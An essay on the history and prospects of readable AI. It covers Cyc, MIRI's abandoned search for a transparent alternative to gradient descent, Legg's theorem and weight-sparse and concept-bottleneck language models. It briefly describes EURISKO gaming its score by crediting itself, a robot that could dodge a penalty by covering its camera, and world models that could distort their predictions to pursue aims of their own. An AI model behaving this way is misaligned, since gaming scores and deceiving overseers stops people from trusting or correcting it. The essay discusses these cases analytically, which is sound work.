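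Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, a sprinkler runs on 20 per cent whether or not it rains, and either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is then dry on 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of days and wet on 44 per cent. If someone finds it wet, the chance that it has rained rises to 0.30/0.44, or about 68 per cent. If they then find the sprinkler running, the chance falls back to 30 per cent, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water. A sensible person would reason the same way, and the model seems clear.

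But the arithmetic would be the same if the five items had random strings for names, or if they stood for a person's sleep and its causes. The words "rain" and "sprinkler" help the reader but don't affect the calculation. Wentworth thinks interpretability means connecting what is inside a model to things in the world, and a label doesn't establish that connection. Someone who finds a node called "tree" still has to check that it responds to trees, just as they would with a unit in a neural network. He suggests we may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least nobody imagines they are readable.

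Cyc's statue example supports Wentworth's argument. People who saw the word "statue" in the system drew on their own knowledge of statues, which the system did not contain. But the argument leaves out that Cyc's staff could trace the wrong answer back through the system's reasoning, find that a rule was missing and write it. They had also connected "statue" to other terms with real statues in mind, so the label at least recorded what they intended. A Bayes net whose nodes a computer has found in data has no such record of intent.

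One of Wentworth's readers wrote that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning", since a neural network would also be readable if people had chosen its weights by hand for stated reasons. Another observed that a probabilistic model may need far fewer parts than a neural network for the same task. This difference matters a great deal if the model needs 5 parts instead of 5,000, but hardly at all if it needs a trillion instead of a quadrillion.

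A third reader argued that a Bayes net limits the kind of calculation a system can perform. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a huge hidden net, they would consider that great progress, even if they couldn't read the net. Anyone who uses a Bayes net knows this from the beginning. I think this is the best reply, and it applies to Cyc. Someone who didn't know what Cyc had stored about statues still knew that it would reach its conclusions by combining stored assertions, and could ask to see them.

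Other readers disputed that a useful model must be too complicated to understand. One gave the examples of the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and a simulator of epidemics. No single person understands the whole of any of these, but teams build, read and repair them. The sceptical reply was that such models, though useful, contain far less knowledge than an AGI would need. Cyc was an attempt to close that gap in the same way, with people writing the knowledge down by hand.

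### Thirty million statements

Reading 30 million of Cyc's assertions, at one every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 42 years. Even then, the reader could not have predicted everything Cyc would conclude, because its conclusions depended on how the assertions combined. People can follow how a system reached one answer more easily than they can predict its next one. The same is true of a large decision tree, a program that applies a long series of yes-or-no tests, because its path in one case is easy to trace but the whole tree is too large to keep in mind. Cyc was only partly inspectable if the standard is whether people could predict its conclusions in new situations, although its staff could question it on any subject before relying on it.

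EURISKO gave an early warning that people can read a rule without understanding what it does. One rule that the program wrote for itself quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat and his colleagues read the rule and at first could not see why it scored so well. They understood only after watching it run that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. They then put part of the program where its rules could not alter it.

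In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the writer 1a3orn attributes the difficulty to the range of things text can describe, not to matrices or labels. 1a3orn argues that any other type of model, trained on all human text until it predicted words as well as GPT-4, would obviously be no simpler, because text can be about anything that exists or might exist, and a model that predicts it well has to represent all of that. 1a3orn adds that matrices are probably the most readable of the general designs known to work. Brains also consist of many simple connected units, but these fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection is laborious.

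1a3orn argues that replacing gradient descent with something else would not make an AGI much easier to understand. The argument is convincing about the amount of knowledge involved, since no one can write a short account of everything, but it is weaker about the form that knowledge must take. The hope it is meant to dispel was that a learning procedure might store each fact in a known format, even if there were a billion facts and people could not read them all. Cyc shows that a very large body of knowledge can have such a format. It does not show that the format can support GPT-4's abilities, and 1a3orn is comparing systems of equal ability. Settling the question would take two equally capable systems, one trained by gradient descent and one that stores what it learns in a known format, and nobody has built such a pair.

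### Numbers in, numbers out

A programmer whose first colleagues were veterans of the expert-system boom described the choice in AI as one between "fancy logic" and "fancy linear algebra", the mathematics of large arrays of numbers. Some people think perception settles that choice. A modest camera gives a robot 640 × 480 × 3 numbers per picture, more than 900,000. The robot has to turn them into something like an 80 per cent chance that the red thing in front of it is an apple and a 15 per cent chance that it is a drinks can. According to the programmer, whatever does this must weigh many small clues, and will inevitably look very much like a giant matrix.

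The programmer acknowledged that people can understand a numerical model when they can understand the clues it uses. An early type of spam filter, naive Bayes, learns how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. If "prize" turns up in 20 per cent of spam messages and 1 per cent of the rest, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. If "meeting" turns up in 1 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of the rest, it divides them by 5. A message containing both has four times the original odds, so a 50 per cent chance of spam becomes 80 per cent. Although the filter learns from data, people can follow its reasoning because each clue is a word they understand. A single pixel means nothing to them, and by the time a system has combined enough pixels to recognise an apple, they can no longer follow the reasons.

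This seems right about the first stage of seeing and hearing, and the history of speech and vision supports it. It has much less bearing on what happens afterwards. A robot could recognise an apple with an opaque network and then use readable rules to decide whether to pick it up. Its designers would know how it made decisions, though they would have to trust the network to have identified the apple correctly. Cyc's input was typed logic, and the difficulties that stopped it did not come from being unable to see.

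People who still want a designed system often cite computer security, where programmers restrict their construction methods from the start. One defender of Yudkowsky's position argued that the same rule applies to complex artefacts in every field, and that there are probably methods that reliably produce a harmless AI.

The defender pointed out that even a tiny program may be too hard to prove things about. One such program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians believe that every starting number eventually leads to 1, but after decades of effort no one has proved it. If a proof about two lines of arithmetic can be this hard, a proof about 175 billion numbers produced by training looks hopeless, and it is sensible to use methods that never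 produce systems so hard to analyze.

This is a persuasive account of security, but it is harder to apply to a mind, partly because a security engineer can state exactly what has to be proved, for instance that no user can open another user's files, while nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for an AGI to be safe. The restrictions also limit what a system can do. The programmer who favoured linear algebra agreed that opaque systems are dangerous, and supported a permanent worldwide halt because logic, in that programmer's view, would never work well enough to replace them. Somebody replied that if the opaque systems will probably kill everyone and the logical ones probably won't, people should agree to use the ones that work worse. That would require people to keep the agreement, and a logical system good enough to be useful.

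Lenat faced a version of this choice when he picked Cyc's language. For many simpler logics, a program can be guaranteed to answer every question in a finite time, but no program can do this for a logic as rich as Cyc's. Lenat could have had the guarantee by restricting what Cyc's staff could write. He and Marcus dismissed these restricted languages as "baby-talk" because they cannot express much of what people say to one another every day.

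## MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

Cyc stored its knowledge in a form that people could read, but people had to enter it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a readable learning method, so that people would not have to do that work. It pursued this from 2017 to 2020, mostly in private, and then gave up. This was the most direct attempt in this history, so the reason it failed matters, but MIRI's own leaders are not sure what the reason was.

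### Messy or principled

The programme grew out of a long argument between MIRI's leaders and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the disagreement in early 2017. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, the kind produced by gradient descent or another large, blind search, while Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI wanted "principled" AI, built on theories that resemble probability theory. Both sides thought that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that it would probably gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure would usually leave the cause in place.

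MIRI's researchers believed that confusing things often have simple, undiscovered principles behind them. They admired how the philosopher Daniel Dennett approached free will, by asking what sort of mental process would make people puzzled about it. Minimax, the rule by which chess programs look ahead, was an example of what they hoped to find. Someone could have discovered it by noticing their own thoughts during a game ("if I go there, she'll take the bishop") and idealising them. People don't play by minimax, but anyone who knows the rule can explain why a program made its move, because they would make the same move for the same reason if they could look far enough ahead.

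On this view, training a network to solve a problem does not explain how to solve it. Mathematicians often judge that an unproved statement is probably true, but it is hard to say how such judgements should work. A network trained to guess which statements are true might do it well, but its method would be buried in the weights, and its makers would understand the question no better than before.

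Christiano's main reason was competition. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so they are unlikely to invent more powerful methods than everyone else, and an aligned AI will fall behind unless it uses the best available technology. For any dangerous system that works well, he wanted a safe one that works well for the same reason. If the dangerous system gets its competence from gradient descent, the safe one should be trained by gradient descent for both competence and alignment. He also thought that technical problems nearly always turn out to be either solvable or impossible for a reason someone can state. Even a clear demonstration that competitive systems can't be aligned would be useful, because it would show rival developers why they had to cooperate.

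Christiano expected people to control a messy system by supervising it, since nobody could read it. In one idealised scheme, *X* hours of human work can oversee roughly *X*^1.5 hours of an AI's work, so 10,000 hours would cover a million. The person checks only a small fraction of the decisions, but might spend a day on one that took the AI a second.

Taylor also mentioned, in support of Christiano's view, that good reasoning may be as messy as biology. AI researchers had often tried to formalise how people do things, but this had not always produced the most capable systems. Deep learning's success suggested that machines acquire good rules of reasoning more effectively by learning them. This argument is close to the bitter lesson, which Sutton published two years later.

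A reader of Taylor's account was more pessimistic than either side. He thought that efficient, aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody would find a deep reason why people couldn't build one. But building one would take longer and cost more than building an unaligned AI, for many untidy reasons involving coding, maintenance and security. He also pointed out that Christiano hoped to match unaligned systems, while MIRI hoped to beat them before they could improve themselves. Other participants came to doubt that "messy" and "principled" were the right words. One suggested that the real question was whether safety researchers should make aligned versions of other people's algorithms or invent their own.

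### New foundations for optimization

MIRI chose to invent its own alternative to gradient descent. It had the money to try because a cryptocurrency boom had brought it generous donations, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). The fullest public account of the plan is *2018 Update*, which several staff members wrote and Nate Soares (2018) endorsed and published under his name. It traces the new research to ideas that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had come up with separately. Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of this work about three years earlier.

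MIRI's most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start for transparency and alignment, as an alternative to gradient descent. It wanted to work out parts of cognition that would be transparent as cognition without being "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, the tradition of hand-written symbols that included Cyc. It also wanted to run experiments on alignment problems that nobody had yet been able to put into a computer.

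Soares said MIRI wanted the new foundations to be "broadly applicable in the same way, and for some of the same reasons" as gradient descent, though it was not trying to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. Gradient descent works for almost any subject because it requires only a system with adjustable numbers and an error whose slope a computer can calculate. The same few lines of code will train a network on chess positions or on speech. A readable replacement would need to require about as little, or people would have to redesign it for every subject.

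MIRI had therefore accepted half of Sutton's position before he published it. It wanted a general method rather than a system built from facts entered by hand. For the time being, it chose not to compete on the other half, which was turning computation into results.

Soares used interval arithmetic to explain how a new method could be valuable without being faster. An ordinary computer program stores a measurement as a single number, and its error becomes harder to track as the calculation goes on. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound and calculates with both. If a length is the square root of something between 3.9 and 4.1, the length must be between 1.97 and 2.03. This takes more work than calculating one square root, but it guarantees that the true answer lies within the bounds. A new kind of optimization might similarly take more computation than gradient descent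 but provide a guarantee that gradient descent lacks.

The work involved a lot of programming, much of it in Haskell, a language in which programs consist of mathematical functions. MIRI's researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that assigns every expression a type, so that a computer can reject many faulty combinations before the program runs. This let them reason about their systems at a high level of abstraction. MIRI (2018) also announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, one of the best-known Haskell developers, who had popularised "lenses", a vocabulary for specifying what to do with one part of a large data structure. He also maintained a library for automatic differentiation, the technique computers use to calculate the slopes that gradient descent needs.

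MIRI did not expect early products, and Soares wrote that the optimization algorithms it was investigating would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". AlexNet had done that and much more six years earlier. MIRI measured success by what it called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old who hears that infinity plus eight is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that eight is zero. Mathematicians eventually found concepts that prevent this mistake, and now anyone can learn them. MIRI thought that terms such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as "infinity" was around 1700.

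Outsiders can't easily see such progress. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave MIRI millions of dollars, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's earlier theoretical work. They decided that their write-ups didn't capture MIRI's views well, and they weren't persuaded by them. Soares acknowledged that for the new programme, outsiders would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

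### Private work and a public verdict

MIRI kept the technical details private under a 2018 policy of not disclosing most results unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares gave several reasons, including haste and the likelihood that half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. The most relevant reason here is that a real theory of optimization might resemble probability theory more than interval arithmetic. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to the discovery of methods that can. Publishing a similar theory of optimization could therefore help people build more powerful AI without making it safer. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions because they no longer avoided ideas that might be dangerous.

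He also listed drawbacks, most of which he expected MIRI to face in full: it would be harder to recruit, raise money, and get criticism from outside scientists. For anyone who wants to learn from the programme, the loss of criticism is the most serious. Outsiders can still play through Deep Blue's games or read Stockfish's deleted code, but they have no MIRI algorithm to test.

The work MIRI published came mostly from its older research on the theory of agents. Before the programme it had produced logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. In 2020 its public work included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses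 a reasoner can consider. MIRI (2020) warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

In the same update, from December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the reason for stopping was that he thought the work was going too slowly given how near AGI might be. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. Many, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind it.

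MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million on all its activities that year, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. This was small compared with the budgets of companies training large networks, but more than Cyc had received in an average year.

MIRI has not reopened the question in its later statements. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes how MIRI supported the 2017 research on a small scale in 2021 and 2022, then turned towards policy and an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. In between, a staff member wrote that the old directions might still offer a tiny scrap of hope. Around the end of 2025 another employee, speaking personally, recalled an ambitious push in which many people researched a speculative idea, and said that it had been the right bet but had led to essentially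 nothing. The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021 but was apparently describing the same programme.

A much smaller attempt followed. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalls asking Soares for a concrete problem outside his main research. One of the two ideas they came up with was a "white-box" system, whose workings people can see, that could solve Winograd schemas. These are sentences in which a pronoun's meaning depends on common sense, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Kwa worked on both ideas on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. One person's part-time effort is little evidence of whether such a system is possible.

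Kmett also left MIRI and went on to design AI hardware, becoming a founder and the chief technology officer of Positron AI. He says he wants to make the kind of hardware that already accelerates AI more useful "for the kinds of things I think we can actually reason about". This work is relevant to a practical handicap that a readable method would probably face. Manufacturers have spent years making chips fast at the arithmetic neural networks need, so a method that needs different operations would run slowly on them even if it were equally good in principle.

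### What the failure is evidence of

MIRI's programme can support the bitter lesson only indirectly, because the work stopped before it produced an optimizer to test against a trained network. Nobody could give both more computation on the same problem and see the network do better, as happened with hand-written chess evaluation.

There is some indirect support, though. Soares had recommended the new directions partly because progress on them was "more scalable in researcher hours" than MIRI's earlier work, which only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up. Good engineers could now contribute too. But progress still depended on people's thinking, which extra computation could not have replaced. Over the same years, researchers could improve language models by training them on more text with more processors, even without new ideas. The contrast is similar to that between Cyc and its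 rivals, except that MIRI's staff had to supply insights rather than facts.

This comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, because no one discovers a general method by adding processors. Researchers worked out how to train networks of several layers by gradient descent in the 1980s. Even counting only from then, trained networks had a quarter of a century to become competitive before AlexNet's victory in 2012, and many laboratories worked on them and shared their results. MIRI gave its alternative about four years, with a small staff working in private. If a readable optimizer is about as hard to discover as how to train deep networks was, we should expect four years of work to fail whether or not such an optimizer exists.

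The three explanations that Soares left open have different implications. If the work was poorly executed, its failure is not evidence against readable learning. If the subject is simply hard, inspectable AGI will come later than opaque AGI, which is the weaker conclusion that the bitter lesson already suggests. Only a flaw in the theory would count against the idea itself, and even then the flaw might be specific to MIRI's theory.

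When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people decided that any approach of this sort was doomed. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported thinks that conclusion was too strong. The researcher credits MIRI with important progress but sees an echo chamber, too much deference to its founders, too little study of other people's work and poor organisation. Secrecy may well have made these faults worse, since it cut MIRI off from the readers most likely to notice them.

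### Legg's theorem

Others think the outcome was already predictable from mathematics. One participant in a discussion about opaque AI argued that a computable theory of learning turned out to be far more complicated than people had supposed, and that Shane Legg had shown why. Legg proved his result in 2006, four years before he co-founded DeepMind, and the case against inspectable AI relies heavily on it.

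Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* is about programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg measured a sequence's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. He put no limit on the data, time or memory a predictor could use.

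For any predictor, we can construct an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that it always guesses wrong, by making each digit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier digits. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, which restores the tie. The sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is simple.

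The program that writes this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Now take a predictor *p* that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The sequence that defeats *p* cannot be one of these, so its complexity must be greater than *n*, and it follows that

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

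where *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that does what *p* does, and *c* is a constant that stays the same for every *p* and *n*. To handle everything up to a million bits of complexity, a predictor must itself be about a million bits long. Predictors that give probabilities instead of definite guesses do not escape the problem. Legg adds that it also affects systems that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

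The theorem applies to every predictor, including the ones gradient descent produces, so it doesn't favor trained networks over readable systems of the same size. It also doesn't rule out a short learning procedure being extremely useful. Deep learning has succeeded even though the code that trains a neural network is quite short.

Legg's bound also excludes what a system has learned from experience. His predictor receives the whole sequence so far as its input, and anything it can work out from that input doesn't add to its length. The extra million bits are information the predictor must start with because it could never get it by observing. A learner that accumulates facts about tires and trophies will become large because there are many such facts, which is clear without a theorem.

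The sequences that require complex predictors are also, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". He proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some point onwards. For the 300th digit the limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, so any sequence that a real computer could keep producing falls well within it. A robot in a kitchen does not need to predict sequences that exceed it.

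The short predictor is even easy to describe and understand. After *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, discards those whose output doesn't match those digits, and copies the next digit from the first program left on its list. But after 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. It may also make any number of mistakes before it settles on the right program, because the proof guarantees only that the mistakes eventually stop.

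So the theorem doesn't rule out readable learners. Together, Legg's two results show that a simple, readable learner can be extremely general if it has unlimited computation, which no real system has. The theorem doesn't address the practical question of how far people can reduce the computation needed without making the method unreadable. Legg suggested that a more useful theory would limit the predictor's resources and consider how quickly it learns, but he expected this to be much harder.

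Another of his results is more awkward for MIRI, which hoped to understand a learner mathematically. It concerns statements that a particular program can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*. In any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express these statements, none of them can be proved once *n* passes some limit, even though infinitely many are true. If a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but by the first theorem no predictor this powerful has one. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices the limit would be around 1,000 bits, the length of a couple of sentences. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

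Legg's argument would rule out a plan that required a proof of universal competence. It does not cover what a designer who cares about safety wants to prove, for example that a system will not change its goals or that it will stop when told to. Similarly, people trust interval arithmetic because its bounds are proven, without needing a proof that it can solve every problem in mathematics.

### Why clear learners become unclear

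In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth argues that learners become very complicated as they approach the best possible performance, however simply they start, and he cites Legg's theorem as one of several pieces of evidence. He wanted to question the ideal of a clean, well-commented program of the kind he remembered MIRI publishing. He called his case intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

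The bitter lesson is another of his reasons. He also applies Legg's theorem to language models, which can pick up new patterns from the text a user gives them. People compare this ability with ideal prediction, but by then the learner is a huge trained model rather than the short training program. This is true of today's systems, but the amount of text they have absorbed explains more of their complexity than Legg's proof does.

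Wyeth also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum that shows another way that programs can lose clarity. For certain problems there is no fastest program, because for any program that solves the problem, another is much faster on nearly all inputs. One of Wyeth's readers explained that the problem in the proof involves running a list of other programs for a very long time, and the faster solutions skip some of this work by looking up the answers in a stored table. An entry in the table might correctly record that a certain program never stops, even if nobody can prove it.

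Anyone who inspected such a program would find a line that made it faster but that no one could check. Blum's problems are artificial, but ordinary learners do something similar. A person who has multiplied seven by eight often enough remembers 56 instead of calculating it. Stockfish's first neural networks learned to recognise at once some of what the older program had to find by search. Any learner under pressure to be quick will tend to replace reasoning that people can follow with stored results that they may not be able to follow.

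However, a system that stores conclusions in advance doesn't have to discard the reasoning behind them. Cyc stored some conclusions this way, and its staff could still ask where they came from. A readable learner could record how it reached each stored result, or reconstruct the derivation on request. Wyeth's tendency is real, but for most of what a system needs to know, it only adds to the transparency penalty.

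His readers disagreed about how much clarity would help. One thought a well-understood design could block particular failures. For instance, if a system had firm limits on the probabilities it could assign, nobody could talk it into absurd gambles by promising it an astronomically large reward. Another replied that even very simple systems can act unpredictably, especially if they modify themselves, so a transparent structure does not guarantee transparent behaviour. MIRI's staff would partly agree. The employee who looked back on the research push said Yudkowsky had always thought alignment would be hard, even for a machine made of parts that people thoroughly understood.

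### Readable goals in an unreadable world

Perhaps only part of a system needs to be readable. In reply to arguments like Wyeth's, several people have proposed dividing a system into a world model, which predicts what will happen, and a separate part that holds its goals and makes decisions. A superhuman AI would know many things that people don't, so they would not be able to understand its world model in any case. They could accept this if they could read its goals and see how it made decisions.

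MIRI's founders had similar ideas long before 2017. According to one reconstruction of their early plans, they meant to start with a fairly simple AI whose goals people had proved to be good, and let it rewrite itself. The final version might be incomprehensible, but the proof would guarantee that its goals had not changed. One obstacle was that a system cannot, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable. If it acts only on what it can prove, it therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Soares said in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of this problem while working on the new research.

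The decision procedure itself could be an ordinary formula. For each action *a*, the system adds up the value *U* of every possible outcome *s*, weighted by its probability:

value of *a* = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

The designers of a household robot might assign a value of 10 to delivering a cup of tea and −100 to breaking a vase. If the robot's world model predicts that the short route gives a 99 per cent chance of delivering the tea and a 5 per cent chance of breaking the vase, that route is worth 9.9 − 5, or 4.9. If the chances on the long route are 90 per cent and 1 per cent, it is worth 9 − 1, or 8, so the robot takes the long route. People can read the values, check the sums, and change −100 to −50 if the robot seems too timid, but they cannot say why the model put the risk of breaking the vase on the short route at 5 per cent.

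AlphaGo was divided in roughly this way, into a readable search and an opaque network, and it was the strongest Go program of its day. The division therefore need not make a system uncompetitive, at least in a game where the goal is easy to state. People also work somewhat like this. *Limits to legibility* compares the search to the part of human reasoning that we can write down and explain to others, and the network to intuition. We often trust people whose intuitions we can't examine if we are confident that we know what they want.

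But the goals have to refer to things inside the world model. The robot's designers wrote "vase", and some pattern of learned numbers has to stand for broken vases. If that pattern responds to the sight of broken pieces instead, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting a cloth over its camera, and the line with −100 in it would still look sensible. John Wentworth's complaint about labels applies here too, and a mistake here would do more harm. MIRI's older research included the same problem, called ontology identification. The problem never arose for AlphaGo, because ordinary code can determine who has won a game of Go.

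The world model might also do more than predict. Soares pointed out that evolution selected brains only for how well they spread their owners' genes, yet produced creatures that enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent that selects a model only for accurate predictions might likewise produce one with aims of its own, which it could pursue by distorting its predictions. Taylor described a stranger version of this worry that applies to Legg's short predictor. A search through all programs will eventually find one that simulates a world with inhabitants. If they worked out that someone was using the output of their world to make decisions, they could give accurate predictions until false ones served their purposes better. This is speculative, and no one would have enough computing power to run that search. But the robot's readable half protects people only if the other half does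 nothing except predict, and checking that would require understanding the half that the proposal allowed to stay opaque.

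## Neural networks trained to be readable

MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent, but developers can also keep it and restrict the networks it trains. Gradient descent still finds every weight, while the restriction pushes it towards solutions that people can follow. Researchers have trained restricted and ordinary language models side by side, so we can roughly estimate the transparency penalty.

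### Removing most of the connections

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because each neuron helps represent several concepts. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to discourage this by allowing each neuron only a few connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

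The OpenAI team trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every step of gradient descent, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. Most of these networks passed 2,048 numbers from layer to layer. A neuron in an ordinary network of that size can draw on all of them, but a neuron in a very sparse network draws on only a handful, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many of them.

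The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a search procedure looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The procedure switched off a component by fixing its output at its average over the training data, so the output no longer carried information about the current text. The remaining components form a circuit. As a further check, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and the network did badly at the task.

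The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The sparse circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, so the network can write the matching mark.

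### Predicting a failure

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. It detects every opening bracket, averages these detections over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Knowing this makes it possible to predict a failure. Two opening brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01, so the network should treat a long nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete network did make this mistake. They also caused errors by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused this mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability too.

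This passes one of Soares's tests for a science of AI, which was to predict a system's strange failures in advance. Nobody had done that with KataGo.

But the team explained only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. A component may also do something different outside the task studied. The explanation of the bracket circuit leaves out nearly all of the 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network. The researchers add that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test. Their own test replaced the output of each supposedly irrelevant component with its average, while the stricter one would replace it with any value it takes in ordinary text.

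*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up this work by examining single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse networks, but not in ordinary ones. Readability therefore seems to extend beyond the few circuits that OpenAI's researchers explained, though not to every weight.

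### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary network of equal ability. Some of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. A sparse network's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so nearly all the operations on the fast circuits would be multiplications by zero. Special chips could help, but the team argues that they could never fully catch up because they would need extra space for wiring to deliver each weight separately. Training also wastes computation because it leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

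The researchers conclude that nobody will train a leading model this way. When they enlarged a network but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became more capable and more readable. But they struggled to keep networks readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same limit and says that sparse training still needs substantially more computation.

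The team suggests training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 for study, or training a sparse network to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow subject such as deception. In a simple version of the second idea, they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark.

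Sparse networks count against the third premise of the argument against inspectable AGI, that inspectable cognition is engineered knowledge, because nobody wrote any facts about Python into them. They fall behind because they get less out of each unit of computation. A pessimist could therefore drop the third premise and argue from the transparency penalty instead, but would need to show that the penalty is large for every readable design.

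It is already much smaller for one alternative. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) restricts a network's activity instead of its weights. A transformer alternates attention with blocks of ordinary neurons. Before each of these blocks, the network represents its current state using a small selection from a very long list of features, and the block receives only this representation. Storing such a list for every layer would take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature's pattern from its position in the list.

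With 205 million weights, this network needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary one to reach about the same accuracy, and each piece of text took 1.47 times as long to process. Training therefore took about 14 times as long. With 1.3 billion weights, it needed 6.7 times as much text and each piece took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. Other versions of the larger network are slower, and Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times for that size.

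The saving comes with less transparency. The features have no names, so people still have to work out what each one means. The method also doesn't restrict the input to attention. Existing tools can extract features from an ordinary network after training, and those features did better than the new network's on a test of how well a language model can describe them. But researchers could change the new network's answers by editing fewer features, which suggests that it uses them.

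### Models built around named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network represent its state in concepts that people have named in advance. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a language model of this kind came within 1 per cent of the accuracy of a version of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, trained to detect the concepts. Its text was also about as fluent as an ordinary model's. However, the researchers measured fluency by how well Llama could predict the sentences, which is weak evidence of how much the model knows or how well it reasons.

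The larger test is Steerling-8B, which also has 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built it at the company Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They used software to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and to label over a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, with them. Just before it produces a word, Steerling represents its state as the sum of some named concepts, some unnamed ones that it found in training, and a remainder. Each possible word's score is the sum of contributions from these three parts. If the named concepts add 3.0 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 1.4 and the remainder 0.6, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 4.4 out of 5, or 88 per cent.

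Steerling's average is also about 88 per cent, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The developers could have raised the average to 100 per cent by removing the remainder. They kept the remainder because the model lost too much capability without it.

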